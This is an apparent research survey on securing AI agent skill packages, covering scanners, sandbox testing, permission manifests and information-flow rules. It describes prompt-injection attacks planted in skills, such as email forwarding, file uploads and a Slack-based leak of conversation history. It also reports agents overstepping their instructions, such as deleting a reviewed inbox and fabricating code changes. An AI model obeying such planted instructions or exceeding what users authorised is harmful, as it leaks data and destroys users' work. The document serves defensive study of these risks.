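Only about one alarm in 36 would be correct, and the scanner would miss 16 malicious skills. On a collection with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. For half its alarms on the marketplace to be correct, it could flag no more than one harmless skill in about 700.

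The ranking of real scanners can change in the same way. At the error rates measured in *MalSkillBench*, the Sentry scanner with a model would catch 157 of the 160 malicious skills but raise about 23,400 false alarms. VirusTotal would catch 35 and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly a quarter of its alarms would be correct despite its low F1 score. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate may be higher in practice, because the harmless skills in the test had already passed ClawHub's screening.

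A precision of 2.8% is far too low for automatic blocking, but reviewers could still use the alarms to decide which skills to read first. To find 90% of the malicious skills, they would have to read 5,136 skills instead of 100,000, which would take about 856 hours at ten minutes each. Ordinary users are in a worse position because they see the warnings without a reviewer's help. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills whose reports they collected. People who see such warnings that often will probably learn to ignore them.

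Benchmark scores can't measure how well a scanner would do against authors who adapt their packages to it. Even a correct verdict applies only to the files the scanner read, so a clean result for the Paperclip clones would have been out of date within days.

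## Sandbox runs that judge actions against the user's task

Whether a package overreaches depends on the user's request, because the same action may be necessary for one request and excessive for another. A scanner's single verdict on a package therefore can't settle the question, and neither can the skill author's declaration. A skill may accurately declare that it sends reports over the network, but sending a report is still overreach when the user only wants to read it. In their January 2026 sandbox runs, Liu and colleagues looked for signs of malice, not for actions that a request didn't need.

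*SkillScope* checks each sensitive action in a skill against a particular request. The tool runs the skill twice on that request, once as published and once without the action, and then rewrites the skill to restrict any action that exceeded the request.

### One action under two requests

*SkillScope* calls this kind of overreach over-privilege, after the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under that principle, a program should run with only the privileges its job requires. The tool considers actions that could do damage, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands or making lasting changes. Such an action is over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it, or if removing it leaves the task complete. For an action *a* and a request *p*:

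over-privileged(*a*, *p*) = ¬Auth(*a*, *p*) ∨ Unnec(*a*, *p*)

Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Auth is true if the request covers the operation, the data it uses, the destination and any side effects. Unnec is true if the action is unnecessary, which requires two things at once (∧ means "and"):

Unnec(*a*, *p*) = CorePres(*a*, *p*) ∧ GoalSat(*a*, *p*)

CorePres is true if the run without the action keeps the main steps and side effects the request required. GoalSat is true if the result still meets the user's goal, even if the output differs.

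The researchers illustrate the definition with repo-assistant, a skill that analyses code repositories. It can also collect details of the user's machine and send its report to a server.

| Action | Request A: analyse the repository, include details of the machine and sync the report | Request B: summarise risky commits locally |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting recent commits | Within scope | Within scope |
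| Writing the report | Within scope | Within scope |
| Collecting details of the machine | Within scope | Over-privileged |
| Sending the report to the server | Within scope | Over-privileged |

Under request A, skipping the upload would leave the report unsynchronised, so CorePres would be false and the upload counts as necessary. Under request B, the user would get the same local summary without the upload. The skill's files and description are identical in both cases.

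Even request A is less clear than it looks in the table. In the example, some of the machine's details come from files that hold secret keys. A user who asks for such details may expect the operating system's name, and would probably not want the agent to read the keys.

The definition needs both conditions because an action can meet one and still be overreach. Suppose the skill could summarise commits only by uploading the whole repository to an online service. The upload would be necessary for request B, but a request for a local summary doesn't authorise it. If a user instead let the agent read anything in the repository, the skill would be authorised to open a file of passwords there, even though the summary doesn't need it.

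### How SkillScope tests an action

The tool first turns SKILL.md and the scripts into a single graph. Each action is a node that records an operation and an object, such as "send" and "report", and its location in the files. Conditions have their own nodes. Links show the order of the steps, the flow of data, and where an instruction calls a script and receives its result. A language model helps interpret the prose, and ordinary program analysis handles the code.

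A model then compares each action with the skill's declared purpose and discards those that clearly fit it. It keeps the doubtful ones, because whether they are acceptable may depend on the user's request. In a test on labelled skills, this step kept 281 of 289 over-privileged actions and 129 harmless ones.

For each remaining candidate, *SkillScope* finds the paths through the graph that lead to it and has a model write a user request for each path. The tool creates anything the request needs to work on, such as a toy repository with a few commits. It then runs the skill in an isolated environment, first unchanged and then with the action disabled. To disable an action, it deletes the instruction or makes the relevant function return immediately.

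A model judges from the first run whether the request authorised the agent's action, and compares the two runs to decide whether the task was complete without it. *SkillScope* confirms the action as over-privileged for that request if the model finds it either unauthorised or unnecessary.

### Over-privilege in published skills

In a test on 200 skills, half of which contained over-privileged actions according to human reviewers, the tool found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 6 of the others, for a precision of 94.06%, a recall of 95.00% and an F1 of 94.53%. Replacing the paired runs with a model's judgement of the files alone lowered F1 to 79.22%. The best of six existing detectors scored 86.87%, although those tools were designed to detect malice rather than over-privileged actions.

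*SkillScope* then examined 68,312 published skills, most of which came from a set of 110,046 listings after duplicates and unavailable packages were removed. It found possible over-privilege in 8,328 skills and confirmed it in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total.

Reviewers checked 300 of the confirmed skills and agreed with the tool on 282, which is better than the labelled test would predict. In that test, the tool wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless skills. At that rate, it would have raised about 3,700 false alarms on the roughly 62,000 harmless skills in the larger collection, whereas the rate in the review would mean fewer than 400. One likely reason is that the researchers chose the labelled skills to cover many kinds of sensitive operation, so the harmless ones were harder to judge than a typical published skill. The reviewers also saw the tool's explanation for each finding, which may have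 made them more likely to agree.

The researchers sorted the confirmed skills by their main problem. In 3,629 skills (55%) it was over-execution, which means running commands, database queries or other code that the task didn't call for. In the other 2,961 (45%) it was over-collection, which covers both gathering too much data and sending it out. A skill called deep-work shows the second pattern. It keeps a local record of the user's working sessions, which is all the agent needs to graph the past week. But when a user asks for that graph, the skill also tells the agent to collect network settings and command history and to send the report to someone on Telegram.

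Instructions caused over-privilege in 5,541 of the skills, and scripts caused it in 1,498, with 449 skills in both counts. A permission check on scripts alone would therefore miss most of these cases.

### Restricting an action without deleting it

After *SkillScope* confirms an over-privileged action, it rewrites the skill so that the agent takes the action only for suitable requests. It compares the generated requests for which the action was acceptable with those for which it wasn't, derives a condition from the difference, and writes that condition into SKILL.md. For deep-work, the condition might be that the user has explicitly asked to send the report to Telegram. If the action is inside a script, *SkillScope* also splits the script into parts so that the agent can run the part it needs.

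This reduced over-privileged actions, counted separately for each request, from 472 to 54 (88.56%) across the 95 over-privileged skills the tool had detected. Thirteen skills still had at least one such action. The researchers attribute the remaining cases to agents overlooking the added condition in a long file and to scripts that the tool failed to split cleanly.

Agents could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks in the test with the restricted skills. When the researchers instead removed the over-privileged actions, agents completed only 144 of the tasks (58%). Some of the failures may have come from damage to the surrounding code, but the result is good evidence that many actions are excessive for one request and essential for another. A marketplace that deleted every action found to be over-privileged would break many useful skills.

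The 88.56% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the researchers tested each condition on the same requests that the tool had used to write that condition. They also ran the restricted skills on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae, and report reductions of 86% to 90%. They measured these reductions against the 279 over-privileged actions seen in their own sandbox, without first running the original skills on each agent. If Codex would have declined some of those actions anyway, its reported reduction overstates the effect of the restrictions.

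The condition in SKILL.md is also just an instruction, which a model may misread or ignore. It could help an honest author fix a careless skill, but a hostile author could remove it in the next update.

### Who decides that a task is complete

In *SkillScope*, a language model judges both authorisation and completion, and the choice of model affects the results. Reviewers had marked 507 of the 737 action-request pairs from the labelled skills as over-privileged. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the tool found 472 of these and wrongly flagged 33 of the other 230. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found 442 and wrongly flagged 23. The researchers suggest that Sonnet was stricter about small differences between the two runs, and so less likely to judge an action unnecessary.

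A harder problem is that users may want more than the minimum. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and the skill also runs the project's tests. A strict judge could call running the tests over-privileged because the fix doesn't require it, but many developers would be annoyed if the agent skipped them. A backup before a risky edit raises the same problem. The count of 3,629 over-executing skills doesn't separate welcome extras from intrusive ones, so it is better read as a count of skills that do more than the request strictly needs than as a count of dangerous ones.

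Removing one action at a time can also give the wrong result when two actions do the same job. If a skill reads a customer's address from two files, each read is unnecessary as long as the other remains. Both are therefore over-privileged under the definition, even though the agent needs one of them to get the address.

*FORTIS* (2026), which tests whether models choose more powerful skills and tools than they need, avoids this by defining the correct choices in advance. It gives every skill and tool a privilege level from 0 to 4. For each request, the correct skill is the least privileged one that can do the job, and the correct tools are the smallest sufficient set at the lowest privilege. Because it evaluates tools as a set, it would keep one of two interchangeable tools. But somebody has to assign the levels and know every adequate combination beforehand, which is much harder for a marketplace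 of unfamiliar packages.

### Whether the generated requests are typical

*SkillScope* starts from a suspicious action and generates a request that should trigger it, then uses the request only if it leads the agent along the intended path. This finds over-privilege efficiently but doesn't reliably show how often users encounter it. Across the published skills, 7,033 of 16,743 generated requests (42%) triggered an over-privileged action. The share among real requests would be much lower if most people used the skills for other things, and could be higher if the affected functions were the popular ones.

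The wording of the user's request also affects how often agents overstep. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and counted how often they did something the user hadn't authorised. In the paired test, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what the user consented to, but it did so 17.1% of the time when the researchers deleted only that statement. The example requests in *SkillScope* tend to specify "locally" or name a recipient, while a real user might just ask for a summary of risky commits.

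A vague request makes it hard to judge what the user has authorised. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the models that approve actions on a user's behalf in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. These checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, such as a rule that it should delete only the user's own files. After the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers wrongly approved 8% to 26% of those 132 actions, down from 67% to 92%. *SkillScope*'s judge sees only the request, so it must also guess such rules.

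The tasks in Qu and colleagues' test did not depend on skills, so agents can also overreach without them. *SkillSentry* accounts for this by running each task with and without the skill and discarding any effect that occurs both times. Omitting the run without the skill raised the average false-alarm rate from 3.2% to 10.0%. But *SkillSentry* judges the remaining effects against the skill's advertised purpose, so if repo-assistant advertised that it syncs reports, an upload could pass even for a user who wanted only a local summary.

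### Mismatches that make no difference to the result

Comparing a skill's documents with its code turns up many mismatches, and reviewers need to know which ones matter when an agent uses the skill. Fan, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (October 2026). They examined 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, with at least one in about two-thirds of the skills. For example, a skill for drawing charts listed version 6 of a software library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another, and its example code did not sort the data as described.

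The researchers then built 49 tasks, each around one inconsistency, and tested three models on each one with no skill, with the original skill, and with a corrected skill that differed as little as possible from the original. They ran every combination three times. A program checked the results, and the table shows the average share of checks that each model passed.

| Model | No skill | Original skill | Corrected skill | Tasks better / same / worse after correction |
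|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.4% | 74.1% | 87.7% | 30 / 10 / 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49.8% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 26 / 9 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% | 13 / 30 / 6 |

Even the flawed skills helped all three models. Correcting them helped Haiku much more, but DeepSeek gained only 2.3 percentage points. Among the tasks whose scores changed, 13 improved and 6 got worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six, so DeepSeek may have gained nothing from the corrections.

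The models did not differ much in whether they saw the flawed skill, since agents read it in 97.1% of runs. They differed in how they responded. Fan and colleagues compared each of the 441 runs with the original skill to a matching run with the corrected one:

| What happened with the original skill | Runs | Average change in score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed the flawed part and failed a related check | 97 | +36.6 points |
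| The agent met the problem but still passed | 155 | −3.8 points |
| The agent failed with both versions | 103 | +3.0 points |
| The agent used the flawed part, with no effect | 39 | −4.7 points |
| The agent read the skill but avoided the flawed part | 34 | +9.7 points |
| The agent never read the skill | 13 | +12.7 points |

In 241 of the 441 runs (55%), the inconsistency did not lead to a related failure. Nearly all the benefit of the corrections came from the 97 runs in which the agent followed the flawed part and failed. This happened in 30% of Haiku's runs, 24% of Qwen's and 12% of DeepSeek's. The most common cause, in 41 of the 97 runs, was documentation that described something the code didn't do.

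Corrections could also do harm. In 28 of the runs that failed with both versions, the corrected skill scored 38 points lower on average, so a team that fixes a mismatch should retest the skill.

These results support ranking mismatches by their effect instead of counting them. But they provide little evidence about security, because the researchers mostly left out code that does more than its documentation describes, which accounted for only 2 of the 1,182 inconsistencies. Fan and colleagues consider such cases typically benign, and most of the omissions in He and colleagues' survey were harmless, but an undisclosed upload is much more serious than a wrong version number. A task score would be a poor way to detect such an upload, because an agent could send a user's files to a stranger and still pass every check.

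The 55% figure also comes from tasks that the researchers wrote to lead the agent to the inconsistency, with inputs large enough that working around the skill would take a lot of effort. In everyday use, agents would probably meet each inconsistency less often.

### Why a single run misses so much

Pandey and colleagues' single sandbox sessions showed that an agent normally uses only a small part of a skill. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) measured this by listing the behaviours that 202 skills prescribe and the condition under which each applies. For example, a PDF skill might cover extracting text, filling in forms and reading metadata, when a task requires only text extraction. Across five combinations of agent software and model, runs exercised an average of 39% to 46% of the listed behaviours, and successful runs exercised 50% to 61%. The lists didn't include hidden behaviour,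 so these figures don't measure how much of it the runs reached.

Repeating a run helps if the agent's behavior varies between runs. If a skill causes an unwanted upload in a random 5% of sessions, one run has a 95% chance of missing it, and ten runs have about a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But repetition doesn't help if the upload happens only when a particular file exists and the sandbox doesn't contain that file.

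*SkillSentry* first reads the package, then creates the conditions that a suspicious action seems to need. One skill it tested, oura-briefing, was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. The tool placed decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming, and the skill's script deleted the decoys anyway. If the folder had been empty, the run would not have revealed the problem.

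Without such guidance, *SkillSentry*'s sandbox runs caught only 8% of the harmful skills in one collection and 4% in another, while the full method caught about 95% or more. These percentages are rough, since their values suggest that each test used about 25 harmful skills.

Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, use a similar approach to detect malicious skills. They describe a file organiser that sends certain files away for "review", which looks harmless until the folder contains a file of login details. Their tool supplies such files, along with fake accounts and saved memories where a skill might use them. It caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless ones. Lan and Xiao say it doesn't search every possible request or setting. *SkillSentry* makes such gaps explicit by reporting a skill as unresolved, instead of safe, when it can't reach the behaviour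 being tested.

All these methods choose what to test from the package's files, but agents often improvise. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the commands written in 40 skills with those an agent issued while following them. Of the agent's 93 commands, only 3.2% matched the skill's text word for word, and 36.6% were of a kind that didn't appear there. Many of these were probably harmless steps such as listing a folder. But if an agent invents a harmful step, *SkillScope* has no action for it in its graph, so it won't test a run without that step.

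## Permission systems that restrict a package while it runs

In a permission system, ordinary software outside the model checks each action and can block it, whatever the model has decided. Scanners, by contrast, only give people advice before they install a skill, and warnings in a system prompt rely on the model to follow them. The conditions that *SkillScope* adds to a SKILL.md are not enforced by outside software either, so an agent can overlook them.

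OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a non-profit best known for web security, describes how Summer Yue of Meta AI asked an OpenClaw agent to review an email inbox without taking any action. The agent deleted large volumes of email before somebody stopped it. The restriction existed only in the request. If the agent had been given read-only access to the mailbox, the deletions would have failed.

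### Four kinds of control

Suppose a document-editing skill contains a planted script that uploads the user's file to a stranger's server. Four kinds of control could stop the upload.

| Control | What it acts on | When it stops the upload | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | One action at a time | The user recognises the action and refuses | Interruptions |
| Tool allow and deny rules | A tool or type of command, usually for the whole session | The rules deny the command that starts the script | Legitimate scripts fail too |
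| Operating-system isolation | Files and connections available to every process | The server is not on the permitted list | All skills in the session share the same limits |
| Package permissions | What one skill may do | The skill has no permission to send data | Somebody has to write an accurate list |

According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, Claude Code offers the first three, with isolation as an option. Gemini CLI's activation prompt covers a whole package at once. OpenClaw is more permissive. According to its documentation, as quoted by OWASP, tools in the main session run directly on the user's machine, "so the agent has full access". Users can turn on container isolation, but OWASP believes most never do.

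These products largely lack package permissions. Even Claude Code's disallowed-tools field works only if the skill's author includes it. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) assume that a skill's tool declaration does not restrict what the skill can do.

When a skill contains scripts, a tool rule applies only to the command that starts a script, while operating-system isolation also limits what the script does afterwards. But isolation can't easily distinguish between skills. If one skill in a session needs to contact a server, every other skill in that session can usually contact it too.

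### What a confinement proof guarantees

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, sets out a mathematical model of package permissions and a tool based on it called SkillFortify. A capability in this model is a pair (*r*, *ℓ*), where *r* is a type of resource and *ℓ* is a level of access. There are eight resource types: the filesystem, network, environment variables, shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and databases. The four levels are ordered:

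none < read < write < admin

A declaration *D* gives each resource *r* a maximum access level, *D*(*r*). A skill is confined if it never uses a resource above that level. For example, a confined skill that declares read access to the filesystem may read files but not change them.

SkillFortify tries to establish this before the skill runs. It reads the package and infers a level *I*(*r*) for each resource, then compares the inferred levels with the declared ones. The proof joins two inequalities for every resource:

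level actually used ≤ *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*)

A program can check the second inequality directly. The first is harder to establish, because the inferred capabilities must cover everything the skill does. SkillFortify looks for URLs, shell commands, references to environment variables and words associated with file operations, and assigns a level to each. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the guarantee covers only the operations the tool extracts. The theorem doesn't cover operations where a script assembles a command while running or reads a server's address from a file, or harm that arises from how a model interprets the skill's prose. This is a large exclusion for skills, since agents often improvise commands that appear nowhere in the package.

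A second theorem covers a sandbox that checks each action as it happens. It makes the following assumptions:

- The skill has no ambient authority, so it can use only what somebody has explicitly given it.
- Nobody can forge a capability.
- Every action passes through the check.
- The sandbox itself has no flaw that lets a skill escape.

Under these assumptions, the result follows almost immediately, because a sandbox that refuses every action above the declared level will never permit one. A skill that calls another skill can pass on only the capabilities it already has, so a chain of skills can't gain access. Building such a sandbox is hard. Bhardwaj presents it as a design for future work, and SkillFortify performs only the static check. By default, most of today's agents let a skill direct the agent to use any access the session already has.

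Even a perfect implementation would permit many attacks. Consider a skill that uploads reports, with read access to the filesystem and write access to the network. If a planted instruction makes it upload a file of passwords to a stranger, the skill stays within its declared permissions, because the permission model has no way to specify a particular file or server. Read access to the network may be enough to leak data, since a request for a web page can carry data in the address. Bhardwaj writes that a skill that passes the check "cannot exfiltrate data", but this is true only if the declaration omits a permission the attacker needs.

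Capabilities limited to individual folders and servers would reduce the opportunity for misuse but not eliminate it, because a user may want to share one report in a folder but not another.

SkillFortify also did well as a scanner, flagging 250 of 270 malicious skills and none of 270 harmless ones. These figures are not evidence for the proof, because pattern matching alone caught all 250 and Bhardwaj generated the harmless skills without any malicious patterns. The 20 malicious skills that SkillFortify missed included all eight that imitated a private package's name, which nobody can detect from the package's contents alone.

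The model may be more useful for setting a company's limits. SkillFortify can refuse to install any version of a skill that needs more access than the company allows, even if the author has declared the extra access. But most published skills have no declaration *D* to compare with their contents.

### How SkillGuard builds and enforces a manifest

*SkillGuard* describes a working prototype of a permission system for skill packages. Each skill gets a JSON manifest. Each entry names a capability, such as writing files, and specifies whether SkillGuard should allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also set limits, such as allowing access only inside the current project.

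The manifest's vocabulary covers 21 kinds of protected object, including files, web pages, cameras and scheduled jobs, and also has permissions for secrets such as access keys. To test it, the researchers read 1,260 published skills and noted every resource that a skill told the agent to act on. All but one of the 1,408 mentions fitted the vocabulary. However, the count excludes 476 skills that mentioned no specific resource, and a permission can fit an action without showing whether the action is safe. For example, "send data to the web" covers uploads both to the user's employer and to a thief.

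SkillGuard uses hooks, which are points where an agent lets outside software intervene. Before each tool call, SkillGuard maps the call to one of its capabilities and looks for a matching entry in the session's policy, which combines general defaults, the loaded skills' manifests and any user approvals.

Shell commands need an extra step, since a single command can do almost anything. A second model reads the command and any script it refers to, then lists the capabilities they require. SkillGuard checks each capability against the policy and blocks the command if the analysis fails. In the document-editing example, SkillGuard uses this step to detect that the script sends data to the web and stops it from running. But the second model only predicts which capabilities the script will use, and this design doesn't restrict the script to those capabilities once it starts. Operating-system isolation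 could enforce that restriction.

The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from *Skill-Inject*, each in a contextual and an obvious version. Two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean skills, which they could run to see how they worked. The manifests averaged 7.4 entries and had 171 in total, so there must have been about 23, each shared by several cases. The table gives results without and with SkillGuard. The last column covers only the contextual cases whose attacks did not destroy the user's work.

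| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

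SkillGuard cut the success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% for contextual attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. This is a real improvement, but contextual attacks still succeeded more than half as often as they did without SkillGuard.

Codex had the largest proportional fall in successful attacks, but it was also the only agent that completed fewer tasks with SkillGuard. It completed a fifth fewer, which the researchers call a slight decrease. They suggest that some manifests lacked permissions the legitimate work needed. The Claude Code results are inconclusive because only five attacks succeeded without SkillGuard. In the original *Skill-Inject* experiment, the same model carried out about 41% of contextual injections, so attack success rates without SkillGuard depend heavily on the test setup.

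The test also favoured SkillGuard by deriving the manifests from clean skills. This resembles an attack in which someone alters a package but can't change its approved manifest. A malicious author would write both the package and the manifest, and could declare web access. A reviewer might ask why a document editor needs it, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone would notice.

### Attacks that need no extra permission

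Many of the attacks that got past SkillGuard used permissions the skill already had. In one, a planted instruction told the agent to forward every incoming email to an outside address for "monitoring". Sending email was the skill's purpose, so its manifest had to allow it.

The researchers propose limiting each skill to named web domains. That would stop a script from contacting an unfamiliar server, but it wouldn't stop this attack, because the forwarded emails would go through the same mail service as legitimate ones. To stop it, the manifest would have to restrict the recipients, but a general-purpose email skill can't list them in advance.

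Another instruction told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document. The attack needed the same read and write permissions as any other edit. No permission rule can catch it, because the harm lies in what the agent writes.

### Two harmless skills that leak data together

Permissions can also fail when each skill is harmless on its own. Gandhi and colleagues examined 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. They found two pairs in which one skill supplied data or instructions that made the other dangerous.

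The two skills in the first pair come from different developers, share no files and don't call each other. One searches the user's past Claude Code conversations, and the other posts messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. In the test, the stored history contained an attacker's hidden instruction from a GitHub issue the agent had once fetched. It also contained a private pricing decision and a fake billing key. When the agent searched the history for a later task, it read the instruction again and could use the Slack skill to carry it out.

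The user had permitted the agent to read the history and to send messages. Neither permission covered sending the history to a recipient the attacker chose, but a system that checks the two actions separately would allow both. Giving each skill its own manifest doesn't solve this, since one skill's purpose is to read history and the other's is to send messages.

GPT-5.2-Codex followed the planted instruction in 2 of 12 runs, and in the other 10 it refused and told the user. GLM-5 followed it in 7 of 12. All the runs used pre-approved shell commands. The second pair was a skill that monitors news feeds and one that diagnoses connection problems using a stored access token. An attacker's feed item could cause the agent to run the diagnostic against the attacker's server, which then received the token. The attack worked in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2 and 6 of 12 with GLM-5.

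These are small tests of pairs the researchers had picked out as dangerous, and they don't show how many people have both skills in a pair installed. Two pairs among 1,587 skills is also not many, although the scanner may have missed others.

### What information-flow rules add

Information-flow rules track data as well as checking actions. Gandhi and colleagues label each piece of data with its confidentiality, which is how widely it may spread, and its integrity, which is how far the agent may trust it to control what happens next. A public web page has low confidentiality, so sending it to someone is harmless. It also has low integrity because a stranger wrote it, so the agent shouldn't let its text determine which command to run. For a stored password, the main concern is confidentiality, and sending it anywhere requires authorisation.

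The labels stay attached to the data. If a program adds web page text to a command, the whole command becomes untrusted and stays untrusted when the program passes it to another function. Under such rules, the Slack message would break two restrictions. It would send private history to an unauthorised recipient, and that recipient would have come from an untrusted GitHub issue.

These rules are much harder to apply to a running agent than to state. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner follows labels only through program code, before anything runs. In the Slack case, no code connected the two skills, so a language model had to propose the link after reading their descriptions and instructions. A permission system would need to follow labels through the agent's conversation, where any sentence the model writes could draw on anything it has read.

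A cautious system could treat everything the agent writes after opening the history as both private and untrusted. That would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from posting a summary of yesterday's work to colleagues when the user wants it to. The strictest version, called noninterference, forbids private inputs from influencing public outputs at all. Useful agents need exceptions, and somebody has to authorise each one. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that security requirements for skills should cover transfers between skills as well as what each skill may do.

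### The permission fields that OWASP proposes

OWASP rates over-privileged skills and weak isolation as high risks in version 0.5 of its list, published in June 2026. For over-privileged skills, it wants every package to have a manifest covering files, network, shell and tools, and marketplaces or agents to reject packages without one. Agents should enforce the manifest while the skill runs, and each skill should have its own limited credentials instead of sharing the agent's keys. Network permissions should name specific domains. OWASP also asks for extra review of any skill that requests write access to files such as AGENTS.md, because edits to them could change the agent's behaviour in later sessions.

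To address weak isolation, OWASP recommends running skills in containers by default, so that users would have to opt in to run one directly on their machine. It also recommends giving each skill its own isolated process. The list includes no tests of how well these measures work.

OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, last updated in April 2026, divides the manifest into specific fields. Its sample skill may read and write one configuration file, contact one domain and use two named tools, but may not use the shell or write to AGENTS.md. These permissions are more precise than SkillFortify's levels because they name individual files and domains. The shell setting is still only true or false, and there is no field for environment variables or credentials, so an author could list a password file under files but could not declare a token stored in an environment variable.

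The format also includes fields for the skill's risk tier, its latest scan result and a digital signature. A signature can show that nobody has changed the package since it was signed, but not that its declarations are true. OWASP warns in its own list that an attacker could assign a destructive skill the safest tier.

The format's sample lists Claude Code as compatible, but Claude Code ignores header fields it doesn't recognise, so a line forbidding shell access would have no effect there. A user might still think the line protects them.

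Rejecting packages without a manifest would probably exclude most packages today, since about seven in eight authors don't even fill in the pre-approval field. Enforcement might also lead authors who now declare too few permissions to declare more than they need, as many Android developers did.

### Blocked work and approval fatigue

Stricter permissions block some legitimate actions and send others to the user for approval. People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Neither prototype test measured it. In the *SkillGuard* experiment, the researchers automatically approved every request that a manifest covered. When Gandhi and colleagues tested their fixes, they played the user and withheld every approval that an attack needed. Real users' behavior will probably fall between these extremes.

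The SkillGuard researchers call their results a lower bound on the protection, because a real user might refuse some of the requests that the researchers approved. This holds only if users never approve anything outside the manifest. In one passage, the paper says SkillGuard blocks undeclared actions, as it did in the experiment, but in another it says SkillGuard asks the user. If it asks, a tired user who accepts every prompt would let through attacks that SkillGuard blocked in the experiment.

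SkillGuard could produce many approval prompts. It is designed to ask the user whenever a skill requests a permission classed as dangerous, and about 53% of the permissions the researchers classified in published skills are in that class. Another 22% are classed as system-level access. Users can reduce the interruptions by approving a permission for the whole session, and any limits in the manifest still apply. This is safer than the approval in the 2025 demonstration, which also covered a later upload. But session-wide approval to send email would still let the agent forward the whole inbox.

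The models that Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested approved more than half of the out-of-scope actions they reviewed, so letting a model answer permission prompts would spare the user but could let many such actions through. A better approach is to ask the user less often and about more specific actions. Gandhi and colleagues did this for the Slack case. The original skill sent messages through the shell, so requiring approval for messages would also have required it for unrelated shell commands. They replaced it with a skill published by Slack that sends messages through a separate tool. The user could then leave shell commands pre-approved and check only the messages.

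They chose that replacement from eight alternatives. One didn't work with the agents in the test, three had no check on sending, and one offered only an optional review of drafts. Two others included instructions for the model to ask the user first, which a planted instruction might override. Only Slack's messaging skill let the agent's software enforce the approval.

The researchers proposed fixes for 55 findings, nearly all of them weaknesses within a single well-meant skill. Forty-seven fixes stopped the attack in all three trials and still let the agent complete the legitimate task. Six gave partial protection, and the researchers couldn't test the other two. Twenty-one of the 55 fixes included a change to the agent's configuration, so they depended at least partly on the user maintaining the right settings.

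Permission checks can also make agents slower and more expensive to run. SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average. Codex's average run time rose from 190 to 365 seconds, partly because it looked for another route after each refusal, and Gemini CLI's rose from 258 to 343. Claude Code's fell from 338 to 193 because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked something. Stopping early was clearly right in one case, where the user had asked for a summary of recent code changes in a folder with no version history. Without SkillGuard, the agent followed a planted instruction to create a history, invented seven changes and took nearly 20 minutes. With SkillGuard, it reported after 80 seconds that the task was impossible.

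Operating-system isolation can block access that no skill should have without prompting the user. A company can keep password folders out of the sandbox and block unknown servers, then reserve prompts for actions that are sometimes legitimate but hard to undo, such as sending a message or deleting files. Package permissions could further reduce those prompts, but only if the manifests are accurate and someone other than the skill's author checks them.
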